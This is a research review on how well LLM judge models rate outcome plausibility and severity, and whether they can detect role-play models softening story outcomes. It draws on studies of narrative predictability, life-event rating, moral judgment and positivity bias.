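The best judge model correctly rated 57% of the 30 sentences just on the implausible side of the boundary (95% interval about 39% to 73%) and 30% of the somewhat plausible sentences, just on the other side. These two middle levels accounted for 34 of its 38 errors. Baghel and colleagues argue that the middle levels require deliberate reasoning that word probabilities cannot supply. Their figures support this only weakly, because the best judge model tied with the probability method on the somewhat plausible sentences and gained most of its advantage at the two extremes.

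Some of the errors reflect real ambiguity. The human raters called the somewhat implausible sentences plausible 43% of the time. At each of the two middle levels, GPT-5.1 agreed with people on whether a sentence was plausible or implausible slightly more than people agreed with one another. When GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human majority, its rating was off by a single level 94% of the time.

Taking a vote among judge models did not help. Six of the eleven judge set-ups (a model with or without reasoning) did comparatively well on the somewhat implausible sentences, scoring between 43% and 57%. A majority vote of those six scored 48%, worse than the best of them alone. Voting corrects errors that judges make independently, but these judges tended to make the same ones, and all eleven set-ups missed the same five sentences.

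### Why the boundary matters for softening

Many softened outcomes are mild and possible, but less likely than the story makes them seem. A judge model that misjudges how likely these outcomes are can miss softening, even if it rates outcomes at the extremes of plausibility well.

In the roof-jump example, the average severity was 3.96 for a fair narrator's endings and 3.45 for the softened model's, a gap of 0.51. If a judge model wrongly treats the unhurt landing as impossible, the fair narrator's average rises to 4.02 and the gap to 0.57. The change is small because that ending had a weight of only 0.02.

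Suppose instead that the judge model overrates the broken ankle, giving it a weight of 0.50 rather than 0.28 and shrinking the other weights in proportion. Expected severity falls to 3.67 and the gap to 0.22, so more than half of the softening goes undetected. Softening would also be missed if the judge model rated the unhurt landing as likely, but STRIVE suggests that judge models seldom make errors that large.

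STRIVE's findings apply only partly to narrated outcomes. Its sentences have no surrounding story, and their plausibility depends mostly on whether a person's job fits the scene. A ballet dancer can go fishing, so the scale measures something closer to typicality than to the plausibility of an outcome. Judging the outcome of a fall, by contrast, requires knowledge of heights, surfaces and bodies.

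The judge models also had more help than a judge of narrated outcomes would have. They checked a proposed level for each sentence instead of rating it from scratch, and their prompt required them to argue for the level above and the level below before deciding. Added arguments can shift plausibility ratings. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better at the boundary.

### Short stories

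SemEval-2026 Task 5 was a public competition in which teams ran their systems on AmbiStory, a collection of very short stories. Each story has a few sentences of set-up, followed by a sentence containing a word with two unrelated meanings, and many also have an ending. At least five people rated how plausible one meaning of the word was in the story, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the systems had to predict the average rating.

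In an example from *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026), John has been saving for a big decision about an anniversary. He tells his girlfriend he will give her a ring, and he is excited to buy the piece of jewellery. People rated the plausibility of "ring" meaning "a characteristic sound" as 1.

The task had two metrics. One was Spearman's correlation with the average human rating. The other, called accuracy, was the share of predictions within one standard deviation of that average. Accuracy is lenient when people disagree. If five people give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, any answer from 2 to 4 counts as correct.

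Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026), in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, describe another entry. The table gives test results from both teams.

| System | Team | Spearman | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nine worked examples | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.755 | 0.798 |
| GPT-4o, three worked examples | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o, explicit decision rules | Wu and colleagues | 0.731 | 0.794 |
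| GPT-5.2, explicit decision rules | Wu and colleagues | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.491 | 0.631 |
| Regression on text similarity | Wu and colleagues | 0.109 | 0.513 |

The GPT-4o system from Wu and colleagues came ninth in the competition. The similarity method reached an accuracy of 0.51 with almost no ability to rank the stories, so an accuracy of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds. The correlations of about 0.75 are more informative, and they show that a judge model can grade an interpretation of a short story much as people do on average.

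The errors were again larger away from the ends of the scale. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 worked examples instead of decision rules, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points for stories with human ratings between 3.5 and 4.5, compared with about 0.69 near the ends. Sumanathilaka and colleagues found that models reproduced human ratings well when people agreed, but less well when the context was ambiguous. They also combined five models, but no combination beat GPT-4o alone on the test stories.

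In this task, systems rate word senses rather than consequences. The evidence for what a sentence means is usually in the text. In the anniversary story, for example, the word "jewelry" determines the intended meaning. A roof scene doesn't include how badly a ten-metre fall should end, so the judge model has to supply that knowledge itself.

Wu and colleagues also told their models that the ending was the strongest evidence, which makes sense for deciding what a word meant. But in a test for softening, the judge model has to assess the ending itself. If it treated the ending as evidence, it might conclude that the roof must have been low because the character landed unhurt.

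### Surprise in whole stories

For complete works of fiction, the closest evidence concerns surprise. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026) compares human ratings of 200 short stories with ratings from one judge model, Llama-3.3-70B. Half of the stories came from a Reddit writing forum and half from five language models. The rubric defined surprise as the ability to astonish the reader, for example through a plot twist or by breaking common expectations.

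On the human-written stories, the judge model's surprise ratings had almost no relation to people's. Part of the reason may be that its scores were nearly all high, averaging 4.77 out of 5, while people's averaged 3.20. But that cannot be the whole reason, because its elaboration scores averaged even higher, at 4.86, and still followed people's ratings more closely than its scores for any other quality.

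The judge model's surprise ratings also had a weak negative correlation with its own perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words of a text are under a language model. A positive correlation might have been expected. This resembles the gap between sentence probability and plausibility in single sentences, except that here the written ratings matched human judgments no better than perplexity did.

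The study is weak evidence about narrated outcomes. It used a single, fairly old judge model, and each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, which limits how strongly any judge's ratings could correlate with them. Surprise also differs from plausibility, but rating either one requires estimating what a reader would have expected at a given point in the story, and this judge model showed no sign of being able to do that.

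### Predicting the ending 100 times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measure a reader's expectations without asking for a rating. Their method, 100-Endings, tests how hard it is to guess the end of a story from what has happened so far:

1. Cut the story off after a given sentence.
2. Have a language model, the sampler, predict how the story ends. Repeat this 100 times from the same point. The sampler is Qwen3-32B, with its randomness turned up so that the predictions vary.
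3. Have a second model, the matcher, compare each prediction with the real continuation and answer yes or no. The matcher is Qwen3-8B.
4. Calculate the share of predictions that miss. Sui and colleagues call this the no-rate:

   no-rate = number of predictions that miss / 100

5. Repeat at sentence after sentence, from 10% to 99% of the way through, and average the results.

For example, with 91% of John Updike's story "Snowing in Greenwich Village" revealed, 45 of the 100 predictions still missed, a no-rate of 0.45.

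Sui and colleagues developed the method because they distrusted the scores that judge models give to fiction. On EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, and it scored stories by leading language models higher than short stories from *The New Yorker*. The table compares those scores with the results of 100-Endings. "Late" covers the last fifth of each story. "Retained" is how much of a peak in the no-rate remains when the rate is at its lowest in the next ten positions, and "reversals" is the share of positions at which the no-rate sharply changes direction.

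| Stories | EQ-Bench score | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Retained | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 0.200 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 0.128 |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 0.166 |
| Ten leading language models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 0.106 |

The AI stories were the easiest for the sampler to predict, especially near the end, where 79% of its guesses matched, compared with 39% for *The New Yorker*.

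The AI stories lead *The New Yorker*'s fiction on EQ-Bench by only about three points, less than the uncertainty of about four points in the magazine's average. But the judge model scored the magazine's fiction far above the amateur stories and still did not score it above the AI ones. Eight of the rubric's criteria concern engagement, surprise and similar qualities, including one that marks down incongruously positive endings. The AI stories also led on those eight criteria alone, by 80.8 to 78.4, so the result is not simply due to the rubric leaving out plot.

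The human checks on 100-Endings are limited. Five experts rated the narrative tension of six stories, and their average ratings correlated with the no-rate at 0.66, but with so few stories the 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00. Three of the experts also did the matcher's task on 600 predicted endings. Agreement between the matcher and an individual expert averaged 62.9%, compared with 70.5% between pairs of experts. The matcher's agreement rose to 68.3% on the endings where two experts had given the same answer, but those were the easier cases.

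The matcher was weakest late in the story, where its kappa was 0.27 and the experts' was 0.50. The largest differences between AI and professional fiction also occur there. The matcher's lower kappa may be due to its instructions, which let it accept a prediction with the right general direction or a similar emotional arc, while the experts had to answer no unless the specific event occurred.

Even with a perfect matcher, the no-rate would measure predictability rather than plausibility. In the roof scene, the most likely ending is a long hospital stay, with a weight of 0.40. A sampler using the true weights would miss this ending 60% of the time, even though it is plausible. A high no-rate can therefore mean either that an ending is far-fetched or that several endings were reasonable.

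### Sampling outcomes instead of rating them

A version of this method could still help measure softening. A researcher would stop the roof scene at the moment of the jump, have a sampler continue it 100 times, and have a judge model rate the severity of each result. The average rating would estimate the expected severity, which the researcher could compare with the severity of the outcomes the role-play model narrated.

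This avoids two of the problems with plausibility ratings. The judge model doesn't have to decide whether a mild ending is somewhat plausible or somewhat implausible, the distinction STRIVE's judges had the most trouble with. The weights also add up to 1 automatically, because each ending's weight is its share of the samples. One hundred samples would be enough for the roof scene, since their average would vary little by chance. The procedure is also repeatable. When Sui and colleagues ran 100-Endings four times on the same 32 stories, the mean no-rate varied by about 0.001.

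This method depends on the sampler producing endings in the right proportions. If it produced the four endings in the same proportions as the softened role-play model, the expected severity would come out at 3.45 instead of 3.96. The softened model would then show no gap, and a fair narrator would appear 0.51 points too harsh. Taking 10,000 samples instead of 100 wouldn't correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong average more precise.

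Sui and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results, asking whether the method measures the stories or the models behind it. As their main precaution, they used Qwen models only for evaluation and had other models write the stories for their own experiments. They also checked that the method ranked professional fiction above amateur fiction. Neither step rules out a bias that language models share. The AI stories may have been easy to predict partly because one language model tends to expect what another would write. If samplers and role-play models are both biased towards good outcomes, using models from different companies would not remove that bias.

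The wording of the sampler's task matters too. 100-Endings has a model predict how the story will end, and a model trained well on fiction may correctly predict that the heroine survives. A test for softening instead requires an estimate of what the fall would do to her under the rules of the story's world. Even when the prompt requests that estimate, the sampler relies on the same kind of word probabilities that poorly separated likely from unlikely events in the study by Kauf and colleagues. The randomness setting also distorts the results, because raising it gives rare endings a larger share of the samples.

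Before relying on a sampler, a researcher could run it on situations with known outcomes, such as falls from recorded heights, and compare its share of deaths and serious injuries with the real rates. This would reveal a bias towards mild outcomes in realistic settings, but not in a fantasy world, which has no injury records.

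## Can judge models tell how severe an outcome is?

Trained people can rate the severity of a written event consistently, provided they have detailed rules and many examples for comparison. Judge models can usually tell good outcomes from bad ones, but they have more trouble judging how much worse one bad outcome is than another, and they often give very different harms similar scores. This is a serious weakness in a test for softening, because a softened outcome is often a lesser harm rather than no harm.

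### How trained people rate life events

Psychiatric researchers who study whether stressful events bring on illness need to know how bad each event was. The person's own account can be unreliable, because depression can affect how someone remembers an event. The Life Events and Difficulties Schedule, an interview that George Brown and Tirril Harris devised, therefore has other people rate the events. Kemner, van Haren and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions*, quote the standard that raters apply: "What most people would be expected to feel about an event", given the person's circumstances and life history. Raters ignore what the person says about their own reaction.

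Min, Mazurka and colleagues (2024), in *Stressful Life Events and Reward Processing in Adults*, used the schedule with 107 adults:

1. An interviewer asks what happened and in what circumstances, but not how the person felt about it.
2. Research assistants write up the events as short accounts and delete any mention of the person's reaction.
3. Two to four raters, who do not know the person's diagnosis, score each event's severity on five levels from "marked" to "little/none". Their manual contains detailed rules and over 5,000 examples.
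4. The raters discuss any disagreements and settle on one score.

Pairs of raters reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.78 for severity. They agreed perfectly on whether each event was independent of the person's own behaviour.

The schedule's procedure is probably the closest human equivalent of rating narrated outcomes. Raters read a short account of something that happened to a stranger, with the stranger's reactions deleted, and score its severity separately from the person's part in causing it. Researchers could likewise remove characters' reactions from narrated outcomes before a judge model rates them. If a role-play model wrote that a character with a shattered leg laughs it off, the laugh would then not lower the severity score.

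A related but quicker schedule gives somewhat lower figures. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* (James, Mathias and colleagues, 2013) followed two experienced raters and three new ones as they scored 1,425 events in the lives of 132 adolescents. In the eight largest categories of event, kappas for severity on a four-level scale ranged from 0.60 for deaths to 0.74 for crimes, with most between 0.60 and 0.69. These figures compare each rater with the team's final score, which that rater helped to decide, so agreement between two individual raters was probably lower. But most events were mild, which tends to lower kappa. Agreement rose over the year as the team gained practice.

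Events in the "death" category averaged only 1.76 on this scale, where 1 means little or no effect and 4 means a great effect. These were the deaths of other people in the adolescents' lives, and a friend who died can be a best friend or someone the adolescent had not seen in years. A rubric for stories also has to specify whose harm counts. If a companion dies, the outcome is as severe as it can be for the companion but may be only moderately severe for the player's character.

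Rating these interviews is not quite the same as rating fiction. Everyone interviewed was alive, so raters never had to score the interviewee's own death, which is the most severe outcome in a story about a fall. The raters also had far more context than a few lines of narration provide. James and colleagues note that the interview, write-up and rating can take more than 30 hours with the original schedule. A judge model with a five-line rubric has none of the 5,000 examples, and it may agree less with people for that reason alone.

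### Moral judgments

Much of the optimism about using models to rate harm comes from a 2023 study in which Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with human ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95.

A model's scores can correlate strongly with people's ratings and still differ from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a newer study, led by Matthew Grizzard, that used 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The team compared predictions by two models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the models' scores clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as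 better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, since the mean of many people's ratings can fall almost anywhere on a scale. Even so, the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

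In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 scenarios from the 2023 study and had people and four models rate each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. But correlation doesn't capture how extreme ratings are, and GPT-4o-mini's average was more extreme than the human average on 29 of the 30 acts. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found a similar pattern in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. GPT-4 models' preferences mostly went in the same direction as people's but were often stronger.

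A severity scale covers only the bad half of such a range. People rated 14 of the 30 acts as unethical, with averages from −1.96 to −3.49. GPT-4o-mini's averages for the same acts all fell between −3.47 and −4.00. For these 14 acts, the published human and model averages correlate at only about 0.56 (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.84). The near-perfect correlation for the full set comes mostly from the easier task of telling good acts from bad ones.

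Crowded severity scores can make a test miss softening even when they correlate well with the correct scores. Suppose a judge model scores the roof jump's four endings, from unhurt to death, as 1, 4, 5 and 5 instead of 1, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation with the correct scores is 0.95, but the gap between the fair narrator and the softened one shrinks from 0.51 to 0.34, so the test misses a third of the softening. If the judge model gives all three harmful endings a 5, the correlation is still 0.88, but the gap is only 0.12.

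Moral ratings are an imperfect measure of severity because they reflect intent and blame as well as harm. Participants in the study by Schröder and colleagues rated starting a false rumour that a colleague used to be a sex worker (−3.14) as less ethical than executing a squad of surrendering troops (−2.49), though hardly anyone would call the rumour the more severe outcome. When a judge model's ratings of such acts differ from people's, the gap may reflect different judgments of blame, and the model might do better if the rubric asked only about harm.

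### Small changes that alter the harm

Schröder and colleagues also changed the meaning of each scenario while keeping most of its words. Several of the changes removed or greatly reduced the harm. The table gives average ratings before and after the changes.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops | Laid off the squad | −2.49 → 0.04 | −4.00 → −3.61 |
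| Shook a crying baby, causing brain damage | Shook a crying baby doll until its battery died | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
| Left children alone in a car for two hours on a hot day | Left them for two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Lashed a pony with a whip | Lashed it with a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the other models' by 0.75 to 1.25. On the reworded acts, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

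Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a text's similarity to familiar text rather than to its meaning. This would often be a problem with narrated outcomes, because a single word can decide how badly a scene ends. "The bolt strikes his shield" and "the bolt strikes his shoulder" share nearly all their words. A judge model that reacts to the crossbow and the strike would give both a high severity score, so it would not detect that a role-play model was softening outcomes if that model kept writing the shield version.

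The finding may not hold for newer judge models. All four models tested were well behind current ones, and one of them, Centaur, is a version of another (Llama 3.1 70B) trained further on human answers from psychology experiments. The reworded sentences were also deliberately odd, with details that rarely appear in stories, such as a blade of grass used as a weapon. But the test is easy to repeat by taking narrated outcomes, changing the one word that determines the harm, and checking whether the severity score changes.

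### Gains and losses

Sums of money provide an objective measure against which to check the spacing of a model's scores, while moral scenarios have no such measure of harm. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how gaining or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the basic version of the test, each amount appeared in a separate prompt, so the model couldn't compare it with any other.

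They then fitted curves to the ratings. In its simplest form, the curve is:

strength of rating = β × (amount)^ρ

Here β is the strength of feeling about £1, and ρ describes how quickly feeling grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the feeling. If ρ is close to 0, the feeling hardly changes with the amount. A standard estimate of ρ for people, based on their choices rather than their reported feelings, is 0.88.

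For the nine instruction-tuned models, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. £12 is 60 times £0.20, but even with a ρ of 0.37, its rating is only about 4.5 times as strong. GPT-4o-mini's ρ was at most 0.03, which makes the rating for £12 at most about 1.1 times as strong as the rating for £0.20. The models often gave small amounts ratings close to their strongest.

A severity judge that behaved this way would react strongly to whether a character was hurt but weakly to how badly. In the roof scene, it would separate the unhurt landing from the injuries but give the broken ankle and the long hospital stay similar scores. The moral ratings crowd together in the same way, but here the amounts being rated are known, so we can confirm that the scores change too little as the amounts change.

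The models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in the same kind of task rate the two about equally. The difference was clear in eight of the nine models. The exception, Llama-3.1-70B, rated losses more intensely below about £2 and gains more intensely above it. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the largest difference, rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only halfway to the bottom.

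If this pattern carries over to stories, a scale that runs from very good to very bad will place harms too close to neutral. A scale for harm alone removes the comparison with good outcomes, but a judge model might still not use the worst levels. Marks and Vollberg suggest that training models to give agreeable answers may contribute. That training is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Llama-3.1-405B, which did not have it, also rated gains more intensely. Marks and Vollberg propose that models may also learn the pattern from human language, in which positive emotion words outnumber negative ones.

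In the moral studies, by contrast, the models scored bad acts too harshly. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, since cheating in an exam and losing £12 are bad in different ways. But a researcher can't infer from a judge model's severity ratings in one domain how far off they will be in another, or even whether they will be too high or too low.

The outcomes in this study were small sums of money, so the results don't cover injury, grief or death. Marks and Vollberg also asked each model how it would feel, rather than how a person would feel. The life-event standard is about most people, and a judge model might use the scale differently if its rubric were too.

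### Rating several outcomes together

Crowding largely disappeared when models could compare outcomes. Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in two further versions, one where the model saw its own earlier ratings and one where it rated all the amounts in a single prompt. They repeated the whole comparison with stock prices that rose or fell by between 0.2% and 12%. The table gives the range of ρ across both models, for gains and losses, and the ratio it implies between the ratings of the largest and smallest amounts. Ratings in exact proportion to the amounts would give a ratio of 60.

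| What the model could see | ρ, money | Largest vs smallest | ρ, stocks | Largest vs smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.16–0.20 | about 2 | 0.26–0.43 | 3–6 |
| Its own earlier ratings as well | 0.34–0.56 | 4–10 | 0.52–0.68 | 8–16 |
| All outcomes at once | 0.87–0.98 | 35–55 | 0.98–0.99 | 55–58 |

The preference for gains was less consistent. When all the sums of money were in one prompt, the preference disappeared for GPT-5-nano, and Kimi K2.5 reacted slightly more strongly to losses than to gains. With stocks, the preference disappeared for both models when their earlier ratings were visible in the context.

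These results suggest having a judge model score several endings of a scene in one prompt. If the broken ankle, the hospital stay and the death appeared side by side, the model might space their scores further apart. The idea is promising, but the evidence is limited because only two models were tested and the answer format changed along with the opportunity to compare. The version with earlier ratings also spread the scores while keeping the format the same, which suggests that comparison accounts for at least part of the effect.

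Rating outcomes jointly may make mild ones look severe. Marks and Vollberg think that models use the other outcomes to spread their answers across the available range. If a batch contained only a bruise, a scratch and a twisted ankle, a judge model might use the whole scale and give the ankle a 5. A role-play model that never narrated anything worse would then seem to narrate harsh outcomes. Ratings that rise in proportion to an amount of money also differ from human ratings, because people's feelings don't grow in exact proportion to the amount.

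The life-event raters in the study by James and colleagues had a way around this problem. They rated each event independently of the ones before it, but a slide showed examples of every possible score for that type of event. The slide always gave them a comparison that did not depend on the rest of the batch. A judge model's prompt could include fixed examples in the same way, though Marks and Vollberg did not test this.

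### Different kinds of harm

A judge model could correctly rate the gaps in severity between physical injuries and still misjudge those injuries against other kinds of harm, such as humiliation or the loss of a home. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a loosely parallel problem with mistakes in text. In the study, 25 students and several models rated picture descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error, in a person's age or gender, or in the type or colour of their clothing.

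People scored colour errors about 12 points lower than age errors when they compared the faulty description with a correct one, meaning they considered colour errors worse. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models scored colour errors slightly higher than age errors, but the differences were small enough to be chance. These models, like people, scored gender errors lowest of the four types.

The level of the scores was also unstable. GPT-4o rated age errors about 32 points higher when it checked the description against a correct text than against the picture, while people's ratings changed by about 2 points between the two.

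The study covered errors in captions rather than harms to people, so it provides no direct evidence about narrated outcomes. It does give a reason to calculate a judge model's offset separately for each kind of harm. Suppose a judge model rates injuries accurately but scores humiliation a point too low. A role-play model whose villains mock their prisoners would then get lower severity scores than one whose villains beat them, even if human raters found the outcomes equally severe.

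### Clinical severity

Mental health studies come closer to testing whether models can judge how badly someone has been affected. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 1,437 responders to the World Trade Center attacks. Eleven models read what each person had said and estimated the severity of their post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers compared these estimates with each person's own score on a standard symptom questionnaire.

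Two experts also rated 187 of the transcripts. They agreed closely with each other (ICC 0.96), but their ratings correlated at only 0.44 with the questionnaire scores. On the same transcripts, the correlation was 0.53 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.59 for GPT-5, both significantly higher than for the experts.

The result is encouraging for judge models, which here drew more from a personal narrative than trained readers did. It also suggests caution about treating human ratings as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. The raters agreed too closely for random error to explain their modest correlation with the questionnaire. They may have shared a mistaken idea of which statements indicate severe symptoms, or people may have reported things on the questionnaire that they didn't mention in the interview. Readers of a story could likewise agree almost perfectly while applying the same wrong standard.

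Narrated outcomes usually have no equivalent of the questionnaire, since a fictional character cannot fill one in. The life-event method would not use the answers anyway, because it excludes what people say about their own reactions. Physical injuries are a partial exception, because medical records of recovery times could show that human raters and judge models both underrate an injury such as a shattered heel.

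A severity judge might also respond to gloomy language instead of severity. Kaliosis and colleagues checked for this in 705 people who had also completed a questionnaire on negative emotions. The model estimates correlated at 0.63 with the severity of the disorder and 0.38 with negative emotion. After adjusting for negative emotion, the correlation with severity was still 0.55, so negative emotion accounted for only part of the models' success. This is reassuring for stories that describe a minor injury in a dark tone, though the participants were describing their own lives, and novelists write differently.

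Correlation again did not show how close the estimates were to the actual scores. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's estimates correlated at 0.43 with the questionnaire scores across all the interviews and were off by 11 points on average. With three worked examples, the correlation stayed at 0.43 but the average error rose to 16 points. When Kaliosis and colleagues adjusted the estimates to match the expected distribution of scores, the average error fell to about 8 points, with or without the examples.

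All these figures come from one interview format and one group of people. The models also estimated lasting symptoms, which is a different task from rating a single event. Someone may have severe symptoms after a fairly minor incident, or few after a terrible one.

### A check on harm that cannot test its levels

The judge's task in *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) looks closer to rating severity. Simulated clients talked to AI counsellors, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the harm in the counsellors' replies from 1 to 5. Each of the 28 kinds of harm had its own five-level rubric, and a score of 2 or more counted as a clinically significant failure.

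To validate the scores, Lee and colleagues had two experts independently label 100 of the dialogues as harmful or not, and report strong agreement between the judge model and people. This check can show whether the judge model separates harmful dialogues from harmless ones, but not whether it rates the severity of the harmful ones correctly. A judge model that scored every harmful dialogue 2 would agree with the experts exactly as often as one that scored every harmful dialogue 5.

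The experts agreed least when the counsellor made things worse by going along with the client. In one of the rubric's examples, a client says herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants and that they would rather take the supplements than their prescribed medication. The counsellor replies that some people prefer natural approaches. The reply is level 4 on the rubric, although nothing in it sounds harmful. Its severity depends on what may happen to the client afterwards, which the dialogue doesn't show.

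In a story, a guard might leave a wounded prisoner to "rest" in an unheated cell. The narration may sound gentle even though the prisoner is likely to die. Human raters may disagree about how much to count the likely death when they score severity, and a judge model's score will depend on the same choice. A validation study for narrated outcomes would therefore need people to score such scenes at every level of the scale, with instructions on whether to rate only what the text reports or also what will probably follow.

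## Do the judge and the role-play model share a bias towards good outcomes?

Language models tend to write kinder stories than people do. It is less clear that judge models also expect kinder outcomes, because most research on biased judges measures other biases. If a judge model and a role-play model share the same bias, the judge will rate softened endings as normal.

### Three biases that look alike

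A positivity bias is a systematic lean towards good outcomes in what a model writes or in how it rates. High scores for a language model's stories can come from this bias, from family preference or from generosity, and each affects a test for softening differently.

A judge model with a family preference gives higher scores to text from its own model family (related models from one company, such as Llama or Qwen). This could distort a ranking of role-play models, but it doesn't by itself favor good outcomes, because it raises the plausibility scores of a related model's harsh endings as much as those of its mild ones.

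A generous judge model scores everything too high. If it adds the same amount to every severity score, the error cancels when it also rates the possible endings. Inflated plausibility ratings are a bigger problem because they make all the endings look about equally likely. If a judge model gave all four endings of the roof jump the top plausibility rating, each would get a weight of 0.25, and expected severity would fall from 3.96 to 3.25. If the list had two different deaths and no unhurt landing, equal weights would instead raise expected severity to 4.25.

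An optimistic judge model overestimates how likely good outcomes are, which directly hides softening. The table shows the weights an optimistic judge gives to the outcomes of the roof jump.

| Narrated outcome | Severity | Fair weight | Optimistic judge's weight | Severity × judge's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Broken ankle | 3 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Long hospital stay | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
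| Death | 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Expected severity is now 3.00, the same as the broken ankle's, so that ending no longer looks too mild. The softened role-play model's endings average 3.45, so they appear 0.45 too harsh, and a fair narrator's appear 0.96 too harsh.

In general, the test measures the difference between two biases:

measured gap = narrator's bias − judge's bias

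The narrator's bias is how far its average severity falls below the fair value, and the judge's bias is how far its expected severity falls below the same value. The measured gap, which is the narrator's average severity minus the judge's expected severity, is 0.51 − 0.96 = −0.45. It reflects only the difference between the two biases, so equal biases give a gap of zero, however large they are. Ranking role-play models by their gaps is more reliable, because a judge's optimism shifts the gap by the same amount for every model that narrates the same scenes.

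### Kinder stories

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia plot summaries of lesser-known films with plots GPT-4 wrote. The researchers disguised the names, then gave GPT-4 each film's genre, opening situation and title. Trained readers classified the shape of 440 plots. The hero's fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. They fell, recovered and fell again in 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's. They rose steadily in 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's.

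GPT-4 started from the films' own opening situations, so happier premises are unlikely to explain the difference. But the model is now several generations old, and films are a poor guide to how events turn out in life. The figures show that GPT-4 avoided unhappy endings that screenwriters chose, but not that its own endings were implausible.

Two studies from 2025 found a similar positive bias in how characters relate to one another. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by four models with 168 by human writers. They divided each story into short passages and used a classifier to label each one's tone. Each pair of characters who appeared together had a link, scored +1 if their shared passages were positive on balance and −1 if they were negative. The average link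 was between 0.24 and 0.66 for the four models and −0.06 for the human writers, so about 62% to 83% of links were positive in the AI stories, compared with 47% in the human ones. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly holds old, out-of-copyright books, so changes in literary style may explain part of the difference.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that messages in group chats simulated by eight models were more positive in tone than those in human chats. The paper suggests that one likely cause is preference data, the records of preferred responses that companies use in training. In widely used preference datasets, the preferred responses tended to be more positive. Companies that train on similar data could therefore give their role-play and judge models the same positive bias.

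Both studies measured tone, and people can speak warmly to each other even when events end in disaster, so neither study shows that the outcomes were too mild.

### Villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested role-play itself. Models played 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. A judge model listed every departure from a character's traits and gave it a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score was:

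score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of penalties) − 0.1 × (largest penalty) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty begins with ordinary selfishness and gets only slightly worse with malice. Telling the story in the third person instead of the first made almost no difference.

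The drop in score from paragons to villains is consistent but small. One extra penalty point lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the total drop equals about one minor slip per character. Some slips did not soften the character, since models often replaced a schemer's subtle malice with open aggression.

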